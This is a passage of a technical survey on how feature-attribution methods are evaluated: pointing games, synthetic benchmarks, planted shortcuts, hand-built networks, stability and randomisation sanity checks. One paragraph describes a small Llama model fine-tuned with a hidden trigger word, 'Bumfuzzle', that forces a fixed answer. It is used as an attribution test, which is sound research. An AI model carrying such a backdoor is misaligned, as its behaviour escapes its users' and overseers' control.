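A mosaic places four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, two from a target class such as "tabby" and two from other classes. The Focus score, by Arias-Duart and colleagues, is the share of the positive attribution for "tabby" that falls on the two cat photographs. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) also uses the negative attribution, which should fall on the other two. Suppose those two show cars, and a heatmap puts 6 units of positive attribution on the cats and 2 on the cars, and 1 unit of negative attribution on the cats and 3 on the cars. Its Focus score is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. Its specificity, the negative share of the attribution on the cars, is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Random attributions score about 0.5 on both.

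Mosaics are better suited than bounding boxes to testing explanations of a model that relies on the background, because a heatmap that marks the sofa in a cat photograph still counts as correct. However, the score doesn't show whether the heatmap marked the cat or the sofa. It also assumes that the model finds evidence for a class only in photographs of that class. Fresz and colleagues tested this assumption with two breeds that look alike, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, and Focus scores were much lower than for cats and cars. Those low scores are only weak evidence against the explanation method, since photographs of either breed may contain real evidence for "Bernese". Rao and colleagues guarantee that the assumption holds by using a network whose output for each photograph can depend only on that photograph.

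With ResNet-50, no method reached a mean specificity of 0.6 on mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a weakness that the additional scores show but Focus does not. The scores are also easy to inflate, because a method that puts all its attribution on one pixel of a cat photograph gets a perfect Focus score.

### Synthetic scenes

Researchers who generate the images can control where the relevant information is. Each image in CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, shows 3 to 10 geometric objects on a plain grey surface and is paired with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The correct region for the heatmap is the set of pixels that show that sphere. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution inside this region. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it, where K is the number of pixels in the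 region. Neither measure requires the heatmap to fill the object. An image with several objects is also a harder test than a photograph with a single dog in the middle, because the correct heatmap changes with the question.

The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. The mean mass accuracies on its correct answers included:

| Method | All target objects | Large target objects |
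|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Object size strongly affects the scores, and methods with blurry heatmaps, such as Grad-CAM, score lowest on small objects. The scores are also best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and reported the one that scored highest. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 when it started from the average colour but 0.27 when it started from a black image, and a user without ground truth would not know which starting image to choose. The highest-scoring method is again the one that Samek helped invent.

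These scores are valid only if the network bases its answer on the object in question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which a network can answer only by looking at the object, and the scores hardly changed. The check supports treating the target object as part of the correct explanation, but other objects may belong in it too. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", a network may have to examine the other spheres and reject them. When the best methods missed the target, they mostly marked other objects, and the benchmark counts this as an error even if the network did use them.

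Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, rule out the background as a clue to the class more strictly. They place six kinds of geometric shape on busy picture-book scenes, draw the scenes from the same distribution for every class, and test on new scenes. Their networks reach about 99% accuracy, which would be impossible using only the background. In ImageNet, a network could use the background, because some bird species appear only in front of trees. High accuracy still doesn't show which part of a shape the network used, since one corner may be enough to identify a triangle.

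*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), goes further by measuring what the model uses. The dataset has 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To find the importance of each part, the researchers render every test bird again without it and record the drop in the class score. An explanation scores well if its attributions rank the five parts in the same order as these drops. The main objection to removal tests is that birds with missing parts would normally be out-of-distribution inputs. *FunnyBirds* avoids this problem by including such birds in the training set, labelled with every species that fits the remaining parts. The test therefore works only for models trained on this dataset.

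Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found that all of them were weak at this ranking of parts. Most methods marked the right regions but got their relative importance wrong. The target ranking may be partly at fault, because removing one part at a time misses parts that can replace each other, like "superb" and "brilliant" in the film review, and the four remaining parts are usually enough to identify one of only 50 species. The researchers acknowledge that their measure assumes the parts act separately. BagNet, which got the highest overall score, nearly meets this assumption because it classifies small patches separately and adds up the results.

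### Synthetic tables with noise features

For tables, researchers can add columns that have nothing to do with the label and measure how much attribution they attract. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated datasets with 20 columns and three classes. In the linear dataset, weighted sums of the first five columns determine the class, and the other 15 are noise. In the interaction dataset, the class is the one with the highest of three scores, after some random noise:

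$$s_0 = x_0x_1 + x_2, \qquad s_1 = x_3x_4 + x_5, \qquad s_2 = x_0x_3 + x_1x_4$$

Six columns matter there and 14 are noise. The correct attribution of a column is the derivative of the true score with respect to that column, times the column's distance from its mean. The benchmark compares rankings by rank correlation, and also reports the share of attribution that falls on noise columns:

| Method | Linear: rank correlation | Linear: share on noise | Interaction: rank correlation | Interaction: share on noise |
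|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.066 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.172 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.160 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.299 | 0.431 | 0.536 |

LIME was close to useless on the interaction dataset, where it put 0.629 of its attribution on noise. Spreading attribution evenly over all columns would have put 0.70 there. LIME's linear model suited the linear dataset. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the gradient-times-input attribution by a matrix that keeps only the directions in which gradients are large across the training set.

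The correct attributions here come from the formula that generated the data, but the network may have learned something else, so Katakam scores only correctly classified rows. But the network reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, and 84.0% on the interaction test set. It must have memorised those errors, and it may have used the noise columns to do so. If it did, some attribution to noise is faithful, and a method that filters it out scores better for leaving it out. Shuffling the noise columns between rows and measuring how much the predictions change would show how much the network uses them.

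### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also add a feature that helps predict the label to real data, then train a model on that data. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text by Bastings and colleagues, which inserts words that reveal the label, verifies that the trained model uses them, and checks whether an explanation method ranks them near the top. Because of the verification step, this test provides stronger evidence than comparing explanations with human rationales.

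Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the verification into a number. They worked with hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class $j$. The spurious score is the probability that adding the shortcut $s$ moves an input into that class, among inputs that the model had placed elsewhere:

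$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big[f(x + s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. They then compared each heatmap of a tagged image with the correct answer for a spurious model, which marks only the tag. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images, and read 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

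| Method | Bone age, model uses the tag | Bone age, model ignores it | Dogs, model uses the tag | Dogs, model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backprop looks excellent at finding the tag in dog photographs, but the columns for models that ignore the tag show that its heatmaps mark it almost as clearly there. The plain gradient's heatmaps match the tag slightly better when the model ignores it than when the model uses it. A planted-shortcut test without a normal model for comparison would have missed both results. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the evaluators knew where to look.

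Another version of the test varies the strength of the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in different shares of the training images of one CIFAR-10 class, "dog". As the share grew, networks classified more patched ships as dogs, and the paper's method, which highlights influential regions of training images, put more of its attribution on the patch. A method that simply highlights conspicuous patches would be less likely to produce these matching trends.

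### Models written by hand

Setting a model's weights is the surest way to know what it does. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs synthetic datasets with small neural networks, each built to show one kind of behaviour, like unit tests in software. In most units, the expected attribution of a feature is the change in output when that feature is set to a baseline of zero. For a weighted sum, this is $w_i x_i$.

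The conflict unit has pairs of features in which one cancels the other. Suppose $x$ would add 3 to the output, but a switch $c$ cancels it, so the output is 0. The expected attributions are 3 for $x$ and −3 for $c$. In the interaction unit, the switch changes the weight of $x$. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$. If $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 6, and the expected attributions are 6 for $x$ and 0 for $c$.

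Other units cover logical AND and OR, features for which zero is a meaningful value (such as a heart rate of 0), and "shattered gradients", where the gradient jumps although the output barely changes. Shattered gradients have no expected attribution, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the explanation changes under tiny changes to the input. The table gives the mean error on the hand-built network, then on an ordinary network trained on the same data. Lower is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

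| Unit | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 / 0.003 | 0 / 0.006 | 0 / 0.001 | 0 / 0.002 | 0 / 0.001 |
| Conflict | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.179 / 0.253 |
| Interaction | 0 / 0.084 | 0 / 0.124 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
| Meaningful zero | 0 / 0.345 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0 / 0.218 | 0 / 0.301 | 0 / 0.247 |
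| Logical OR | 0 / 0.034 | 3.287 / 0.066 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.352 / 0.180 | 0.064 / 0.063 |
| Shattered gradients | 1.896 / 17.943 | 1.896 / 96.579 | 0.825 / 0.999 | 2.089 / 4.652 | 1.972 / 55.196 |

Every method passes the weighted-sum test. Gradient-based methods fail the conflict-unit test because the two features cancel and push a neuron to zero, where its gradient is also zero, so neither feature gets any credit. The linear fits of KernelSHAP and LIME do poorly wherever the network is far from linear.

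Some of these failures come from the benchmark's own conventions. The expected attributions for a conflict come from switching on $x$ before $c$, and those for an interaction come from switching on $c$ before $x$. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it gives 1.5 and −1.5 in the conflict example and 4 and 2 in the interaction example, and it cannot pass either unit exactly. As with the model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, knowing how the network works doesn't settle how to divide the credit. Passing the unit for meaningful zeros doesn't show that a method can handle them. Lee and colleagues want a heart rate of 0 to receive credit, but replacing 0 with a baseline of 0 changes nothing, so their formula gives an expected attribution of zero.

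The benchmark is most convincing when the right answer does not depend on a convention. In another unit, some features add the same amount to every class score. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so those features should get no attribution. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting the step reduced the error to 0.

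### From hand-built models to trained networks

The second figures in the table show that results on hand-built networks may not hold for trained ones. On the interaction unit, Integrated Gradients was exact and Shapley sampling was not, but on trained networks their errors were 0.084 and 0.074 respectively, a small gap compared with the spread of about 0.07 between runs. On the conflict unit, Integrated Gradients had three times the error of Shapley sampling on the hand-built network, but about the same error on trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads a conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. The comparison is imperfect because they score the trained networks against the rule they wrote for the hand-built ones, and the trained networks follow that rule only approximately.

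In their language-model test, they fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and both did so every time. Five attribution methods ranked in the same order on both versions, which suggests that rankings can carry over, but the scores did not. Deleting one word at a time assigned all of the attribution to the trigger in one version and a share of only 0.078 in the other. Successful fine-tuning shows that the trigger produces the answer, but the other words may still affect the answer's probability.

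The ranking of methods also depended on which trained network was being explained, both in FunnyBirds and in the removal tests of Duan and colleagues. One FunnyBirds finding did match evidence from real photographs. It concerned ProtoPNet, a network whose explanations pair patches of the test image with similar patches from training images. Only 510 of 1,000 pairs had a body part in common, and an earlier study with people had reached a similar conclusion about the method.

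Katakam's results carried over less well to two real datasets, about incomes and credit card defaults. ROAR could barely separate the five methods there, and AGOP-IxG came last on incomes. ROAR doesn't score single predictions, so these results neither confirm nor refute the synthetic one. A hand-built model is best at showing that a method can fail. If a method gives credit to a feature with no effect in a ten-feature network, users should know about that fault, but passing the test shows only that the method handles that one behaviour in that one network.

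### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the tests so far, the evaluator knew about the tag and looked for it. A hospital engineer who receives a model that relies on tags would not know about them. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this situation by comparing the heatmaps of spurious and normal models on images without the shortcut. If the heatmaps look alike, the engineer cannot use them to spot the problem. On the bone age task with the tag as the shortcut, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods.

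Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut. Guided Backprop's figure supports this well. The other methods' figures are low on their own scale, so their heatmaps did differ, but a difference alone does not indicate a shortcut, because two normal models may also produce different heatmaps. Even a faithful heatmap is limited here, because it cannot mark a tag in an image without one.

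Sometimes a heatmap marks the spot where a shortcut usually appears, even when the shortcut is absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner. On images with the square, the highest point of the heatmap fell on it 96% of the time for gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the highest point still fell on that spot 56% and 92% of the time. A heatmap that repeatedly marks an empty corner would give an engineer a reason to search the training data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is also more hopeful than Adebayo and colleagues, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

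Whether people would notice is a separate question, and Adebayo and colleagues put it to 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Each participant rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One group had a warning about possible shortcuts and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores from TCAV (which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes), the most influential training images, or predictions alone. The median ratings of the spurious model were:

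| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the model, although the explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3. The influential training images lowered the normal model's rating by the same amount, which suggests that the drop reflected general caution more than detection of a problem. With a warning, only TCAV led participants to reject the model, and TCAV requires the user to name the concept to test.

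A user who suspects nothing also has to come across the tagged images. If 2% of the X-rays have a tag, ten randomly chosen heatmaps will include none from a tagged image about four times in five. This is one reason to group the heatmaps of a whole dataset before anyone looks at them.

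## Measuring stability, dependence on the model, and simplicity

Few evaluators can write their own model or plant a shortcut in its training data. With any model, though, they can check how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, whether it changes when the model changes, and how many features it relies on. None of these checks compares the explanation with the reasons for the prediction, so a useless explanation can get a perfect score on each.

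### Stability under small changes to the input

If two photographs look identical and the model gives them the same scores, people expect the same explanation for both. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) slightly changed a photograph of a bull mastiff. The predicted probability moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap became very different. Sarpong and Commey warn that an attacker can produce almost any attribution map this way while hardly affecting the prediction.

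Two measures of stability are common. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the explanation of the prediction at input $x$. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, is the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input. The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides each change in the explanation by the change in the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\|, \qquad \hat{L}(x) = \max_{0<\|y-x\|\le r}\frac{\|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|y-x\|}$$

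Lower is better for both measures. The toy network's output levels off at *x* = 1. For an input of 0.95 and a radius of 0.1, the gradient is 1 at the input and 0 just past *x* = 1, so its max-sensitivity is 1. The gradient drops over a distance of about 0.05, so its Lipschitz estimate is about 20. At an input of 0.999, the Lipschitz estimate is about 1,000, while max-sensitivity is still 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays finite in such cases. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 is much steadier. Its attribution equals the output, so at 0.95 its max-sensitivity is 0.1 and its Lipschitz estimate is 1.

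Evaluators can't try every nearby input. Yeh and colleagues draw random ones, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use an optimiser to search for the worst case. Either method can miss the worst case, so the results are lower bounds on instability. The optimiser was limited to 200 explanations per input for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. LIME still stood out as unstable on handwritten digits, and a longer search could only have made its score worse. Categorical data, such as COMPAS, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared each defendant with similar defendants in the test set.

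Halving all the attributions also halves the max-sensitivity, so an evaluator has to put different methods on a common scale before comparing them. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compute the average change over 20 random perturbations as well as the maximum, because a low average can hide one very large change.

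An unstable explanation may also accurately describe an unstable model. In the toy network, the gradient jumps because the slope of the output jumps at *x* = 1. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that locally smooth models tend to have stable explanations, so a stability score partly measures the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the amount of stability required should depend on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic reactions to background noise, while someone using the model to study a disease may want only the features it uses consistently.

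### Comparing explanations only when the prediction stays the same

Suppose a little noise changes the prediction for a photograph from "horse" to "cow". The explanation should then change too, to show what counted in favour of "cow", but max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate count that change as instability.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore compare two explanations only if the model's top class stays the same. They rotate each image by 15 degrees, shift it sideways by 20 pixels, brighten it by half, add noise, or compress it heavily as a JPEG. They then average three similarity scores: SSIM, the rank correlation between the attributions, and the overlap between the 100 highest attributions in each map. They tested four methods on four networks and about 70,000 images. The results for ImageNet were:

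| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The table shows rank correlations on the usual scale, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The suite rescales them so that 0 becomes 0.5, which makes the 0.21 for Integrated Gradients look like a moderate 0.603. Two unrelated rankings therefore add about 0.17 to the combined score.

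Grad-CAM had the highest combined score for every dataset and network. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this is because its heatmaps are coarse. With 7 × 7 cells on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so small local effects average out. Grad-CAM probably also benefits because the suite doesn't realign the heatmaps of rotated and shifted images with the originals before comparing them. A heatmap that correctly follows a horse 20 pixels to the right therefore loses points it would have kept by staying in place. Coarse heatmaps are less affected by shifts smaller than one cell.

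The same problem weakens the finding that geometric changes disturb explanations more than changes in brightness or noise (combined scores of 0.497 and 0.557). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that this finding mostly compares rotation with noise, because the top class almost never stayed the same after a shift or a change in brightness.

They also report that without the filter, up to 99% of the pairs would have compared explanations of different classes. We can learn little from this about ordinary classifiers, because they gave each network a new, untrained last layer for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and classified CIFAR-10 images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The figures also conflict, since on average 63.3% of ImageNet predictions reportedly survived the five changes, but the highest survival rates listed for each change average only about 41%. The filter is a sensible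 idea, but these numbers don't show how often it matters in practice.

The explanation may also need to change when the top class stays the same. The model's confidence could fall from 95% to 40%, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar list as a limitation. The explanation may need to change even when the score is identical. The film-review classifier gives 0.9 to a review containing "superb", "brilliant" and "pleasant", whose Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. Without "superb" the score is still 0.9, but "brilliant" alone now contributes what the two words contributed together, so the Shapley values become 0, 0.8 and 0.1. This change is correct, but a stability score would count it as a fault.

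### Scrambling the model's parameters

An explanation of a model should depend on that model, unlike the outlines drawn by an edge detector. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the parameter randomisation test to catch explanation methods with this fault:

1. Explain a prediction of the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and explain the same class for the same input again.
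3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original. Lower similarity is better.

In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

On an ImageNet network, the heatmaps of the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those of Guided Backprop hardly changed, even when every parameter was random. A random network has learned nothing, so a heatmap that looks the same for both networks can't show what the trained one learned. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several randomization steps. Their rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included the signs.

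Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the images. Guided Backprop still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten digit. They used a small network with a single convolutional filter to show where such outlines can come from. The gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the filter has learned.

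### Objections about signs, tasks and noise

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) responded to an early version of the study, which had reported that Integrated Gradients was insensitive to the network's parameters. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero in any network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. If the comparison ignores signs, these zeros all share the lowest rank in both explanations, so the rank correlation is about 0.98 even when the other attributions are unrelated.

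When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They got nearly the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying the image by random numbers, because bright pixels then get large attributions whatever the network does. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. Yeh and colleagues found a similar effect after randomising only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The correlation for Integrated Gradients was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without, and for the plain gradient it was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 without.

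So Integrated Gradients does depend on the parameters. The unsigned comparison still matters for people who look at heatmaps coloured only by attribution size, because they can't see the signs that changed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a good explanation marks the digit for a trained network and may well do so for a random one. They built tasks in which explanations of the trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image combined a photograph from one group of classes, such as "espresso", with a photograph from another, such as "baboon", and the label was always the class from the first group. Guided Backprop marked both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided Backprop therefore depends on the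 model at least sometimes, but it isn't clear how often, because Yona and Greenfeld show this with a few example heatmaps.

The experiment with planted hospital tags also provides evidence against Guided Backprop, which marked the tags in dog photographs almost as clearly when the model ignored them as when the model used them. The models in that experiment were fully trained, so the objections to randomisation don't apply.

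Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods when the researchers randomised the network's parameters, but clearly better when they replaced the highest-ranked image regions with blurred copies. Binder and colleagues give two reasons why the randomisation test may be misleading here.

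The first is that noise improves the score. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two heatmaps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the heatmaps are random noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.04 and a typical $C_2$ of 0.0009, the factor is about 0.01, so the heatmaps count as almost completely different. A method that returns fresh noise every time therefore gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

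The second reason is that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the upper layers can't either, even when randomised, so a faithful explanation gives the grass no attribution before or after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron with random weights, and one group is ten times as active as the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely alter the class scores.

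Most of these researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly in the test they criticise. They also acknowledge that their removal test has the same problems as other removal tests. But their point about noise follows from the formula for SSIM and doesn't depend on which method is better. They accept that explanations should respond to the parameters, and recommend using the test they criticise only to decide whether a method responds at all. A method whose similarity falls to 0.1 isn't necessarily better than one whose similarity falls to 0.3.

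### Revised tests, and what a pass shows

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages the explanations of 50 noisy copies of each input before measuring similarity, and randomises the network from the input upwards. Averaging made the gradient methods look less sensitive to the parameters, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains only a small part of the differences. Averaging also changes the method being tested, because it turns the plain gradient into SmoothGrad.

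The second test, Efficient MPRT, compares the original explanation $e$ with the explanation $\hat{e}$ from a completely random network, and doesn't use a similarity measure. It sorts the attributions of each explanation into a histogram and computes the entropy ξ, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly across the bins:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{b} p_b \ln p_b, \qquad \mathrm{eMPRT} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

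Here $p_b$ is the share of attributions in bin $b$. Suppose the original explanation has 90% of its values in one bin and 6%, 2% and 2% in three others, which gives an entropy of 0.42. If the random network's explanation has 25% in each bin, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is about 2.3. A method that always returns noise gets a score near zero, because its entropy is about the same for both networks. This fixes the problem with noise, but the histogram ignores where the attributions are, so the score is also zero if the heatmap moves from the horse to the sky and keeps the same values.

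Failing a randomisation test is strong evidence against an explanation method if the evaluator randomises the whole network, keeps the positive and negative signs that users will see, and chooses a task where the right explanation should change. Otherwise, the task or the similarity measure may be responsible for the failure. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the parameters in some way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a network from the top down, finds low correlations, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Noise would also have produced low correlations, so they don't support this conclusion.

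### Entropy and Gini sparseness

Simplicity scores measure how strongly an explanation concentrates on a few features. The usual complexity score divides the absolute value of each attribution by their total to get a share $p_i$, and computes the entropy of the shares. Gini sparseness applies the index that economists use for income inequality. With the $d$ shares sorted from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th smallest, the two scores are

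$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad G = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} (2k - d - 1)\, p_{(k)}$$

A simple explanation has low entropy and high Gini sparseness. For attributions of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80. The sorted shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, with weights of −2, 0 and 2, so the Gini sparseness is (−0.2 + 0 + 1.4)/3 = 0.40. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 = 1.09, close to the maximum of ln 3, or 1.10, and the Gini sparseness is (−0.6 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.07. The first explanation is simpler by both measures.

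The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of features, so raw scores are not comparable across datasets. The datasets Pereira and colleagues used have between 4 and 1,776 features, so the maximum ranges from 1.4 to 7.5. Dividing each score by its dataset's maximum puts the scores on a common scale.

A concentrated explanation is easier to read, but it is faithful only if the model also relies on few features. If a model adds up 50 blood values with equal weight, any faithful explanation of it will have high entropy. Explanations that researchers have deliberately made worse can even get better scores on these measures.

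### Filters and secondary criteria

Suppose the film review also contains the word "film", which the classifier ignores. The table compares the review's Shapley values with two explanations that never change. The change is the distance between the explanations before and after removing "superb", which leaves the classifier's score at 0.9.

| Explanation of ("superb", "brilliant", "pleasant", "film") | Change | Entropy | Gini sparseness |
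|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Always (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Always (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Both constant explanations are perfectly stable. The last one is also as simple as possible, even though it gives all the credit to a word with no effect. A randomisation test would reject it because it stays the same for every model. But a method could use the model's parameters to pick one word position at random and then mark it in every review. Its explanations would be perfectly stable and simple, and it would usually pass the randomisation test, since changing the parameters would usually change the position.

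The randomisation test is therefore most useful at the start of an evaluation. It takes little work and can rule out methods whose explanations don't depend on the model, but methods that pass still need a test of faithfulness.

Stability works better as a secondary criterion, for choosing between methods that are about equally faithful to the same model. In Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the gradient-based explanation had an infidelity of 0.25 and a max-sensitivity of 1.16. Averaging it over noisy copies of the input gave 0.24 and 0.59, so the averaged version is the better choice. An explanation optimised for removing square patches had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing such patches should still prefer it. A stability score is also useful for finding individual predictions to check, since a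 large change in the explanation may mean that the model is erratic.

Simplicity is also a secondary criterion, and it matters most when the reader can take in only a few features. A credit denial notice that lists four reasons leaves out less if those four account for most of the attribution. If the model used twenty factors, a simpler explanation would make the notice tidier but less accurate.

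## Predicting the model's outputs from its explanations

An accurate explanation should also help predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Someone who learns that a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark should expect it to label a photo of a cow "horse" if the photo has the same watermark. Simulatability is how well a person or another program can predict a model's outputs using its explanations.

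Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a test called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input with its explanation and predicts the model's output. But many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability along with its weights, so the person only has to copy the probability.

### People who predict the model before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by explaining some examples and testing people on others:

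1. Participants study 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The score is the gain in accuracy from step 2 to step 4. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so participants could not succeed by giving the true label. In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

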